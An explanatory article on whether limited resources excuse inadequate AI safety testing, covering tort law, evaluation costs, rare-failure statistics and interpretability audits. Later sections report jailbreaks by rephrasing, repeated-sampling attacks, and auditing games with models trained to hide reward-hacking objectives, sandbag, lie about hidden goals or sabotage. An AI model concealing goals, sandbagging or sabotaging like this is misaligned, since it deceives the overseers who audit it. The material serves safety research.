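# Lack of resources as a defence for inadequate AI safety testing

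## What it means to say a safety test was unaffordable

Companies, universities and individuals that build artificial intelligence models often test them before release, which takes money, computing power, skilled people and time. Sometimes a released model causes harm through a fault that more testing would have revealed. The developer may admit this but argue that it lacked the resources for more testing. It is then using lack of resources as a defence, to avoid liability or reduce it.

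The defence can come up in an injured person's lawsuit, in a regulator's inquiry into why a developer left out a test, or in a debate over how strict a new AI law should be. Its strength depends a great deal on what the developer means. "We could not afford it" can mean that the test was beyond current science, that it was not worth the cost, that the developer did not have the money, that testing would have delayed the release, or that the company's own budget did not cover it.

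### How developers test a model before release

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or how often it gives dangerous medical advice. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully before others do, for instance by looking for wordings that get past its refusals. An *interpretability audit* examines the model's internal workings as well as its outputs to look for hidden faults or aims. Its methods are unsettled, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that interpretability techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

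The results of evaluation and red-teaming depend on *evaluation coverage*, the share of situations in a model's actual use that testing has sampled. Full coverage is impossible for a model that millions of people use for different purposes. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got past a model's safety training simply by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. They also describe models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers adjusted them to sound warmer. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

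A developer could nearly always have tested more, and after an accident someone can usually describe a test that would have caught the fault. The dispute is over whether the developer should have run that test beforehand, when the fault was only one of a great many possible faults.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has finished a model with a 1% chance of having a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Another round of testing would find the fault half the time if it were present, and fixing it would be free, so the testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm. The testing costs $2 million or, in a variant of the case, $8 million. The developer skips it and releases the model, which turns out to have the fault and causes the $1 billion of harm.

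The developer is either a company with $10 billion a year in revenue, a startup with $1.5 million left, or a university lab that gives the model away and earns nothing from it. No real developer would know the odds this exactly. The prices are round figures to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of what real testing campaigns cost.

### Five meanings of "we could not afford it"

Sometimes the developer means that nobody knew how to run a test that would have found the fault. Money makes little difference here, so the $10 billion company is no better placed than the startup. The claim is often plausible. Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. But known methods might still have found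 a given fault, as they would have half the time in the invented case. *Feasibility* means whether anyone can carry out a measure at all, technically or economically. The term covers this claim but, depending on how a law defines it, can also cover claims about money.

A developer may instead mean that the test cost more than it was worth. The *cost of a precaution* is what a safety measure takes in money, time and trouble, whoever has to pay for it. At $8 million, the campaign costs more than the $5 million of expected harm it would prevent, and this is so for all three developers. The company takes in $8 million in about seven hours. It could easily pay, and it would still be right that the campaign was poor value. (American lawyers know a comparison of this sort as the Hand formula.)

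*Affordability* is whether a particular developer has the means to pay. The startup facing the $2 million campaign is $500,000 short, even though the test is well worth buying. A claim that testing was unaffordable is harder to believe from developers of the most capable models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that anyone who can pay for the computation such models need can also pay for most or all of a serious risk-management programme. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a $2 million campaign is 1% or less of that. This argument does not apply to a startup that adapts somebody else's model, or to a university lab.

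Time can also limit testing. Even a cheap test can delay a release, and Bengio and colleagues note that a firm which delays for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The family of Adam Raine makes a similar allegation about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a suit over his death. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, the company's chief executive brought forward the 2024 release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Even if the allegation is true, "impossible" is a strong word, because someone chose the release date and could have moved it.

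Testing of a later model was reportedly under similar pressure. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times account in which testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3. People involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, though less time need not mean less coverage if a developer automates work that people once did by hand. Delay is part of the cost of a precaution, but how much of it should count is debatable, because a sale lost to a rival is the rival's gain and may leave the public about as well off as before.

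Lastly, the firm may have chosen a budget that left no room for the test. Suppose the $10 billion company gives its safety team $1 million for the year. The team can truthfully say that it could not afford a $2 million testing campaign, but the company can't make the same claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes similar accusations in suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026, mainly over safety claims that they call unfounded. They accuse OpenAI of failing to fulfil a pledge to direct a larger share of its computing power to safety research, and of hurrying from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. No court has ruled on whether these accusations are true. If they are, the shortage resulted from how OpenAI allocated its resources.

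Whether a developer lacked the money for a safety test or chose not to budget for it can depend on the date one considers. A startup with $1.5 million on the day of release may have had $20 million a year earlier and spent nearly all of it on training and marketing, setting nothing aside for tests it knew it would need. Its claim at release that it cannot afford those tests can be true and still conceal the earlier decision to spend the money on other things.

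### What an injured person has to prove

Most claims of careless testing would come under negligence, a branch of tort law, which lets the victims of civil wrongs sue the people who injured them. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

*Duty* means that the developer owed the injured person some care. It is seldom hard to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk.

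*Breach* is a failure to take the care that the law required, and most arguments about unaffordable tests are arguments about breach.

*Causation* has two parts. The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two is not too remote.

*Damages* are the money a court awards for an actual injury. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that risky conduct is not grounds for a claim if it injures nobody. Courts readily accept bodily harm and property damage as injuries, but often reject claims for purely financial loss.

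The invented case raises a problem with causation, because Choi gives the standard of proof as more than 50% likelihood and the campaign would have found the fault exactly half the time. A claimant who argues that the developer should have run the campaign therefore falls just short of proving that it would have saved her. She has a better argument that the developer should not have released the model without the campaign, since there would have been no harm without the release. The problem would disappear if the campaign found the fault 51% of the time, so it has little bearing on whether a developer's lack of money ought to matter.

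Plaintiffs can also sue under *strict liability*, where a defendant may have to pay for harm even after taking all due care. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads both defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability as well as negligence. An argument about what testing was reasonable directly addresses the negligence counts, but it would be irrelevant under a fully strict rule.

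### Justification, excuse, mitigation and compensation

The question of whether lack of resources should "excuse" a developer combines several requests that criminal lawyers distinguish most carefully. John Gardner's *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* gives the example of a man explaining why he hit somebody. If he says "I had to protect myself", he is offering a *justification*, meaning that hitting was, all told, the right thing to do. "I finally lost my temper" is an *excuse*, because he accepts that hitting was wrong but presents it as an understandable human reaction. Some pleas are hard to classify. If a fire engine driver runs a red light on the way to a fire and causes an accident, legal systems may differ over whether the driver acted rightly or only understandably.

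On the usual view, an excused person did wrong but does not deserve blame. The law professor Mitchell Berman disputes that criminal law distinguishes excuse from justification this way. In *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* (2003), he argues that a justified act is not a crime, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable for it. The disagreement matters less here because, on both accounts, only a justification clears the conduct itself.

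The company that declines the $8 million campaign offers a justification. It says that skipping the test was the right decision given what it knew, and that the disaster does not change that. The startup that could not find $2 million for a test worth $5 million is in a weaker position, because it can hardly say that things went as they should. It argues that somebody ought to have run the test but that it was unable to, which sounds like an excuse.

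This matters because tort law "has little patience for excuses", as Goldberg writes in *Inexcusable Wrongs* (2015). He said in a lecture, reported in Harvard Law School's *Goldberg marks his appointment as Eli Goldston Professor of Law*, that the law does not let people off "even when we have a pretty good explanation for why we did wrong". Likewise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), a defendant in negligence can escape liability by showing that the conduct was reasonable, but not by showing that they were blameless or could not have met the standard. Choi applies this to AI, arguing that the law would expect an unpaid hobbyist, like a paid expert, to know whatever a reasonably prudent modeller would know. That is discouraging for the university lab, but Choi is writing about knowledge and skill, and it takes a further argument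 to show that a lack of money should be treated the same way.

A plea that does not prevent a conviction may still reduce the punishment, as *mitigation*. Gardner describes the list of possible mitigating factors as almost a free-for-all. A regulator that found the startup at fault could similarly set a lower fine because the firm was small and nearly out of money.

*Relief from paying compensation* is different because compensation depends on the size of the victim's loss, and the victim bears whatever the developer does not pay. A developer can get some of this relief without a court granting it because, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a company's financial resources limit what victims can extract from it. With no insurance, the startup's $1.5 million would cover 15 cents of every $100 of harm. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages a court might award *judgment-proof*.

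### Where the argument slips

Set out in steps, the defence looks like this:

1. The law requires only reasonable precautions.
2. The cost of a precaution bears on whether it is reasonable.
3. This test cost more than the developer had.
4. Therefore it was reasonable to leave the test out.

The opening premise and the one about cost are right for negligence, if not for strict liability. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an online casebook, reproduces the relevant section of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. The section's primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the "burden of precautions" against it. The premise about the developer's funds is a factual claim, and it is true for the startup.

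The conclusion still does not follow. Premise 2 is about cost, which matters because the price of a test can be weighed against the harm it would prevent. Premise 3 is about affordability, which compares that price with the developer's funds. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a further premise, that reasonable care never requires a precaution the particular developer cannot pay for. That premise may be defensible, but the developer has only assumed it.

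Suppose a company that can afford a $2 million testing campaign and a startup that cannot both release the same model without running it. The campaign would have prevented $5 million of expected harm in either case. If the defence works, the company was careless but the startup took reasonable care, even though they exposed the same people to the same risk. On the economic theory of negligence set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would be a mistake, because whether a precaution is rational depends on its expected costs and benefits and not on who bears them.

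This mistake is easy to make, partly because of the word "burden". In ordinary English, a $2 million bill is a heavier burden on a startup than on a company that earns that much in under two hours. The Restatement's standard is also reasonable care "under all the circumstances", and a developer's lawyer could argue that having $1.5 million left is one of them, which would be a good starting point for anyone trying to rescue the defence.

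Even then, the argument would show only that the startup did not have to buy the test. Releasing the model was a separate decision. The startup could not pay for the test with $1.5 million, but it could have delayed the release until it raised another $500,000, or not released the model at all.

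## What red-teaming and evaluation cost, and what more of them would find

The campaigns in the invented case cost $2 million and $8 million. Published prices for real tests cover a much wider range. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of such prices, lists a data-analysis test that can cost as little as 19 cents to run. A trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology cost $1.9 million. A developer who says "We could not afford more testing" may therefore mean a trivial sum or a very large one. Whether the extra testing would have found the fault depends mostly on how often the fault appears.

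### Published prices

Most published prices are for running a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The expensive benchmarks mostly test *agents*, which are models that work through a job in many steps using tools such as a web browser.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. They produced scores and full logs of what the agents did, and the researchers used another AI model to search some of the logs. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. An accuracy score would not have revealed either. The team left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected that evaluation alone to cost about $20,000.

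Running one agent through one benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. Hugging Face lists a maximum cost of $2,829 for GAIA, a set of questions that require web research. One agent that cost about that much answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch. The attempts cost about $8,000 in total and an AI grader adds $66 per paper, which Hugging Face rounds to a total of about $9,500. The AI grader already saves money, since expert graders needed tens of hours per paper. A version of the benchmark that checks the agents' code without running it costs less than half as much.

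The price also depends on how the tester sets up the agent. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic that found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, much of it due to the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Kapoor and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy on the web-browsing benchmark from a $171 set-up as from a $1,577 one. A developer that quotes a single price for a test may have chosen an expensive way to run it.

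These benchmarks mainly measure ability, which matters for safety when the ability is dangerous. Automated red-teaming looks for harmful behaviour directly and can be fairly cheap. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a system that evolves better methods of attack. It puts the cost of one run, which takes five days, at $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for renting processors.

Studies that need human subjects cost far more. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, close to the cost of the cheaper campaign in the invented case. METR gives estimated costs of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, though testers can reuse a benchmark on later models.

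*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the trial's AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. This expensive trial corrected the impression given by cheaper biology benchmarks, on which models had been outscoring experts. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

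Staff and time were bigger obstacles to running the trial than money. It took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks participants spent on the tasks. METR concludes that skilled staff are scarcer than funds, and that such studies do not fit between the end of a model's training and its release. It suggests running them perhaps twice a year, separately from any one release, with AI companies pooling the cost. A developer that says it lacked the money for a study like this may instead have lacked the people or the time.

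### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers can make question-and-answer benchmarks much cheaper by asking fewer questions. Hugging Face reports that HELM, a large benchmark from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run across 30 models. Other researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut an exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because most questions do little to separate one model from another.

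Agent benchmarks have proved harder to shorten. The best method Hugging Face reports keeps only the tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task is still long and has many steps, and the same agent may pass it on one run and fail it on the next. Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten benchmarks in which the agent must train a model.

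Shortening an evaluation, when it works, preserves the ranking of models, which is of limited use to a developer looking for a rare fault. A rare fault is a failure at something the model nearly always does well, and the 30%-to-70% rule excludes those tasks. To measure its model's reliability, a developer has to repeat the same tasks. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Hugging Face calculates that repeating Kapoor and colleagues' full exercise eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

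### How results depend on the tester's computing budget

An agent stops when it finishes the job or when its budget runs out. Testers usually set the budget in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the budget is too small, an agent may fail a test of, say, hacking ability that it would have passed with more tokens, and the developer will conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is.

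The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they have the same chance on a 14-hour task. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so safety testers on a tight budget miss the abilities they would most want to know about.

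Kapoor and colleagues list a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, one of the costlier models of 2025. At that rate, a 50-million-token attempt at one task would cost at least $750 before any discount, compared with about $38 for a 2.5-million-token attempt.

Extra computing reveals much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models token budgets well above the usual, with five attempts at each task and many chances to submit an answer. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On a benchmark of software repairs, where testers already use large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Scores on a benchmark of medical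 conversations also rose by only 0.3 points, even though the new budget was several hundred times the usual one. A bigger token budget could therefore greatly change a developer's view of its model's hacking ability while barely improving a test of its medical answers.

AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, found that extra budget seldom helped with hacking tasks until about November 2025, but that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. A budget that was adequate for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next. This seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that setting models to reason harder gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But reasoning harder at each step is different from having a larger total budget and more attempts, and models have changed since.

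### What a clean result proves

If a developer runs its model many times and sees no failure, a simple calculation that statisticians call the *rule of three* shows how much this proves.

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one run, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

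(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting 300 clean runs. This does not mean the model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

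The number of runs needed, and therefore the cost, grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The table uses two prices per run: the $1.84 average from Kapoor and colleagues, and the $466 it costs to attempt and grade one paper in *PaperBench*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $466 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $140,000 |
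| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $14 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $1.4 billion |

These figures cover computing and automatic grading, but not the people who design the tasks and study the results. Almost any developer can afford $550, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for missing a fault that turns up once in 100 short runs. It is a more plausible explanation for failing to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million. The startup's last $1.5 million would buy about 815,000 runs at the lower price, enough to rule out a rate of about 1 in 270,000. A rate of 1 in a million still matters for a popular product, because a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about once a day.

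Standard safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. One of the most widely cited has 520, and passing all of them shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 times would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. According to Kaur, a clean result on such a benchmark is good evidence about harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, but not about much rarer harms.

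More testing of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. In the invented case, the $2 million campaign halves the expected harm to $5 million. A second campaign, if its runs were independent of the first, would prevent another $2.5 million, half of what was left. A third would prevent $1.25 million, less than its $2 million cost, so even the company with $10 billion a year would have reason to stop after two. A different kind of test might still be worth paying for, because it could cover areas the earlier runs missed.

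### Where the rule breaks down

Test prompts are seldom independent. Testers often write one prompt and produce many variants of it, and a model that refuses one variant is likely to refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants in each family and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes go together. With 25 variants to a family and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 30,000 runs are then worth about 8,800 independent ones, and it would need about 102,000, at a cost of $188,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation.)

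The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. A model that passes 30,000 runs in English could fail half the time in Welsh, and the clean result would put no limit on the Welsh failure rate. Buying more English runs would not solve this problem of evaluation coverage. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. By one measure of wording, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference may not be a defect, because the test prompts imitate attackers and most of the real users were not attacking anything. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how good the imitation is.

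Attackers cause a further difficulty because they look for requests that work and can keep trying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 plainly harmful requests, with no special wording to get past a model's training, and sent each one 10,000 times to each of five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model that fails once in 10,000 tries may be quite safe for an ordinary user, but it offers little protection against someone who uses a program to repeat the same request thousands of times.

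Skilled red-teamers can turn this to the developer's advantage, because they also search for what works. If a team can break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. The team's success rates are hypothetical, though, and a developer can check its own team's rate only by testing the team on a model known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rate. The real rate would be lower still if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

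A red-team campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on the model's answers to earlier ones. A developer that reports "10,000 red-team prompts without a failure" therefore cannot use the rule of three to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

A developer can sometimes estimate how likely a rare failure is without seeing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model's replies are partly random. A request that gets a refusal today may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, which the researchers call its *elicitation probability*. This probability is tiny for most requests but much higher for a few, and the highest probability among the requests sent is likely to rise as users send more.

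That growth is fairly regular. The researchers convert each request's elicitation probability, *p*, to a score of −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The tester therefore measures *p* for a small sample, fits a line through the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of requests expected after release.

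To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of requests to predict how risky the riskiest request in a larger set would be. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

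A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. A developer may still be able to use such a forecast to decide whether to look harder before release, and it needs a hundredth of the requests. But the method assumes that later users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did and will not adapt to the model's replies. The researchers also checked it only up to a few hundred thousand requests, while popular models receive billions.

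Angell and colleagues tackle a narrower problem, the chance that one particular request will produce a harmful answer. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it runs, and they collect answers from that version, where harmful ones are common. Then they correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = (chance that the real model gives this answer) / (chance that the unsafe version gives it)

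If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers collected estimates the real model's failure rate. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. In the researchers' tests, it matched the results of brute-force repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

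This weakens the claim that a rare failure was too expensive to measure, at least for a developer with full access to its model. A startup that rents somebody else's model over the internet usually cannot alter the model's internal activity, so it could not use this technique however much money it had. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. So a rate that is accurate for one wording may be badly wrong for another, although the researchers had some success predicting the risk from untested requests.

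Both methods start from a harm that the tester has already named, so neither would help a developer that had not thought of the harm. Jones and colleagues had their list of substances, and Angell and colleagues had a program that judged whether an answer was harmful.

### Falling prices and rising ones

Testing a model of any given ability is quickly becoming cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of agent runs fell at the same rate, the 30,000 runs that cost $55,000 would cost about $4,200 after one year and about $330 after two. The saving comes largely from newer models that do the same work for less, so it would not necessarily help a developer still testing an old, expensive model.

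Finding out what the newest models can do is expensive, because models that reason at length do better the more one spends on running them. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the researcher Ben Cottier puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. Once a model has shown a new ability, the price of using it falls fast, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the earlier data Cottier gives, and many more people can get hold of it. If nobody pays for the expensive test at the start, the first clear evidence of a dangerous ability may come when that ability is already cheap to use.

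The two trends are compatible because Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed score, while Cottier is concerned with the best score that anyone can reach. METR's review of ways to measure AI ability cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that makes the same distinction. A fixed level of ability gets much cheaper, but the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. AISI's results suggest that this is partly because newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a tester whose budget stays the same will miss more each year.

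A university lab whose model is about as capable as the leading models were two years earlier can use tests that others have already built for such models, and running them costs a small fraction of what it once did. The rising costs fall mainly on companies at the frontier. A startup that builds a product on another company's newest model is in the most difficult position, because it has to test frontier abilities with far less money than a frontier company. It can rely on the model's developer for some of the testing, but that developer may never have tested the model with the startup's tools, instructions or customers.

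## What interpretability audits can show, and whether they can yet be required

An interpretability audit might reveal a fault that does not show in a model's behaviour during testing. A developer that skipped such an audit could argue that it was too expensive, or that these audits are not yet reliable enough to be worth requiring. The second argument does not depend on the developer's resources, so it would be as good for a company with $10 billion a year as for a startup.

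### What an auditor does

The auditor first needs access to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. People can't interpret these long lists of numbers directly, so the auditor also needs a tool. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns from examples, say of honest and dishonest answers, and looks for the same pattern elsewhere. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into *features*, each of which tends to be active when the text involves a certain theme. An *activation oracle* is another language model that answers questions about the activations.

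*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One copy of a language model turns an activation, *h*, into a short description in English. A second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone, producing *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the finished tools capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training does not check whether the descriptions are true, and they often contain invented details, so an auditor has to treat them as leads to be checked.

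The same researchers investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

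An auditor can also test a hypothesis by changing the activations. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and converted that edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

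### Auditing games

Nobody has a list of the hidden faults in a real model, so researchers test audits with *auditing games*. One team plants a fault in a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and conceal the reason. To win, an auditor had to discover that all the odd habits came from one objective, exploiting the reward model's errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three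 of the four human teams found the objective.

Some of the best evidence that looking inside a model helps auditors comes from a replication of this game. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in an open model and trained it to resist questioning. Behavioural methods almost never revealed the objective, but one internal feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias. That feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who did not already know the objective might have ignored it.

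The 2025 game did not include innocent models designed to look suspicious, so it gives no false-alarm rate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. *Sandbagging* means performing worse on a test than one could, which might make a dangerous model look safe. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. Probes gave better evidence than reading transcripts, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

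The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors ultimately classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than expected from random guessing. However, the red team had built the models to defeat the auditors, and accidental faults may be easier to find.

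### Automated auditors

Expert auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat an audit many times. One agent found the objective from the 2025 game in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Its successes depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

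A tool that describes a model's activations in English makes access to the training data less important for an audit. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that had no training data found the objective in less than 3% of runs without the tool, and still only 12% to 15% with it.

AuditBench covers a wider range of faults. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another AI model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that read the target's internals did as well. The scoring is lenient, because the agent makes ten guesses and needs only one to be right. Every model has a planted fault, so AuditBench cannot measure false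 alarms.

Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, and found that agents did better on models that more readily put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). Models may not describe real faults as readily, so success on planted ones can also mislead.

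*Telling FIBS* (2026) does report false alarms. It tested detectors on eight models that lied about hidden goals, with each detector set to flag at most 2% of honest answers. In the median case, an activation oracle caught 43% of the lies, a probe 40%, and the model's self-report 39%. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, the oracle would catch 43 of them and could wrongly flag up to 198 honest answers. At that upper limit, about four in five alarms would be false.

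### When cheaper tests find the same fault

Interpretability tools have helped in some cases. One AuditBench model had a bias against AI regulation, which an agent found in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. The agent found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two purely behavioural tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped reveal this behaviour, but having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

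Behavioural audits can also be quick. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores pointed to only one saboteur, because averaging obscured the incriminating conversations. The models were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the result does not show that the method would catch a model trained to do so.

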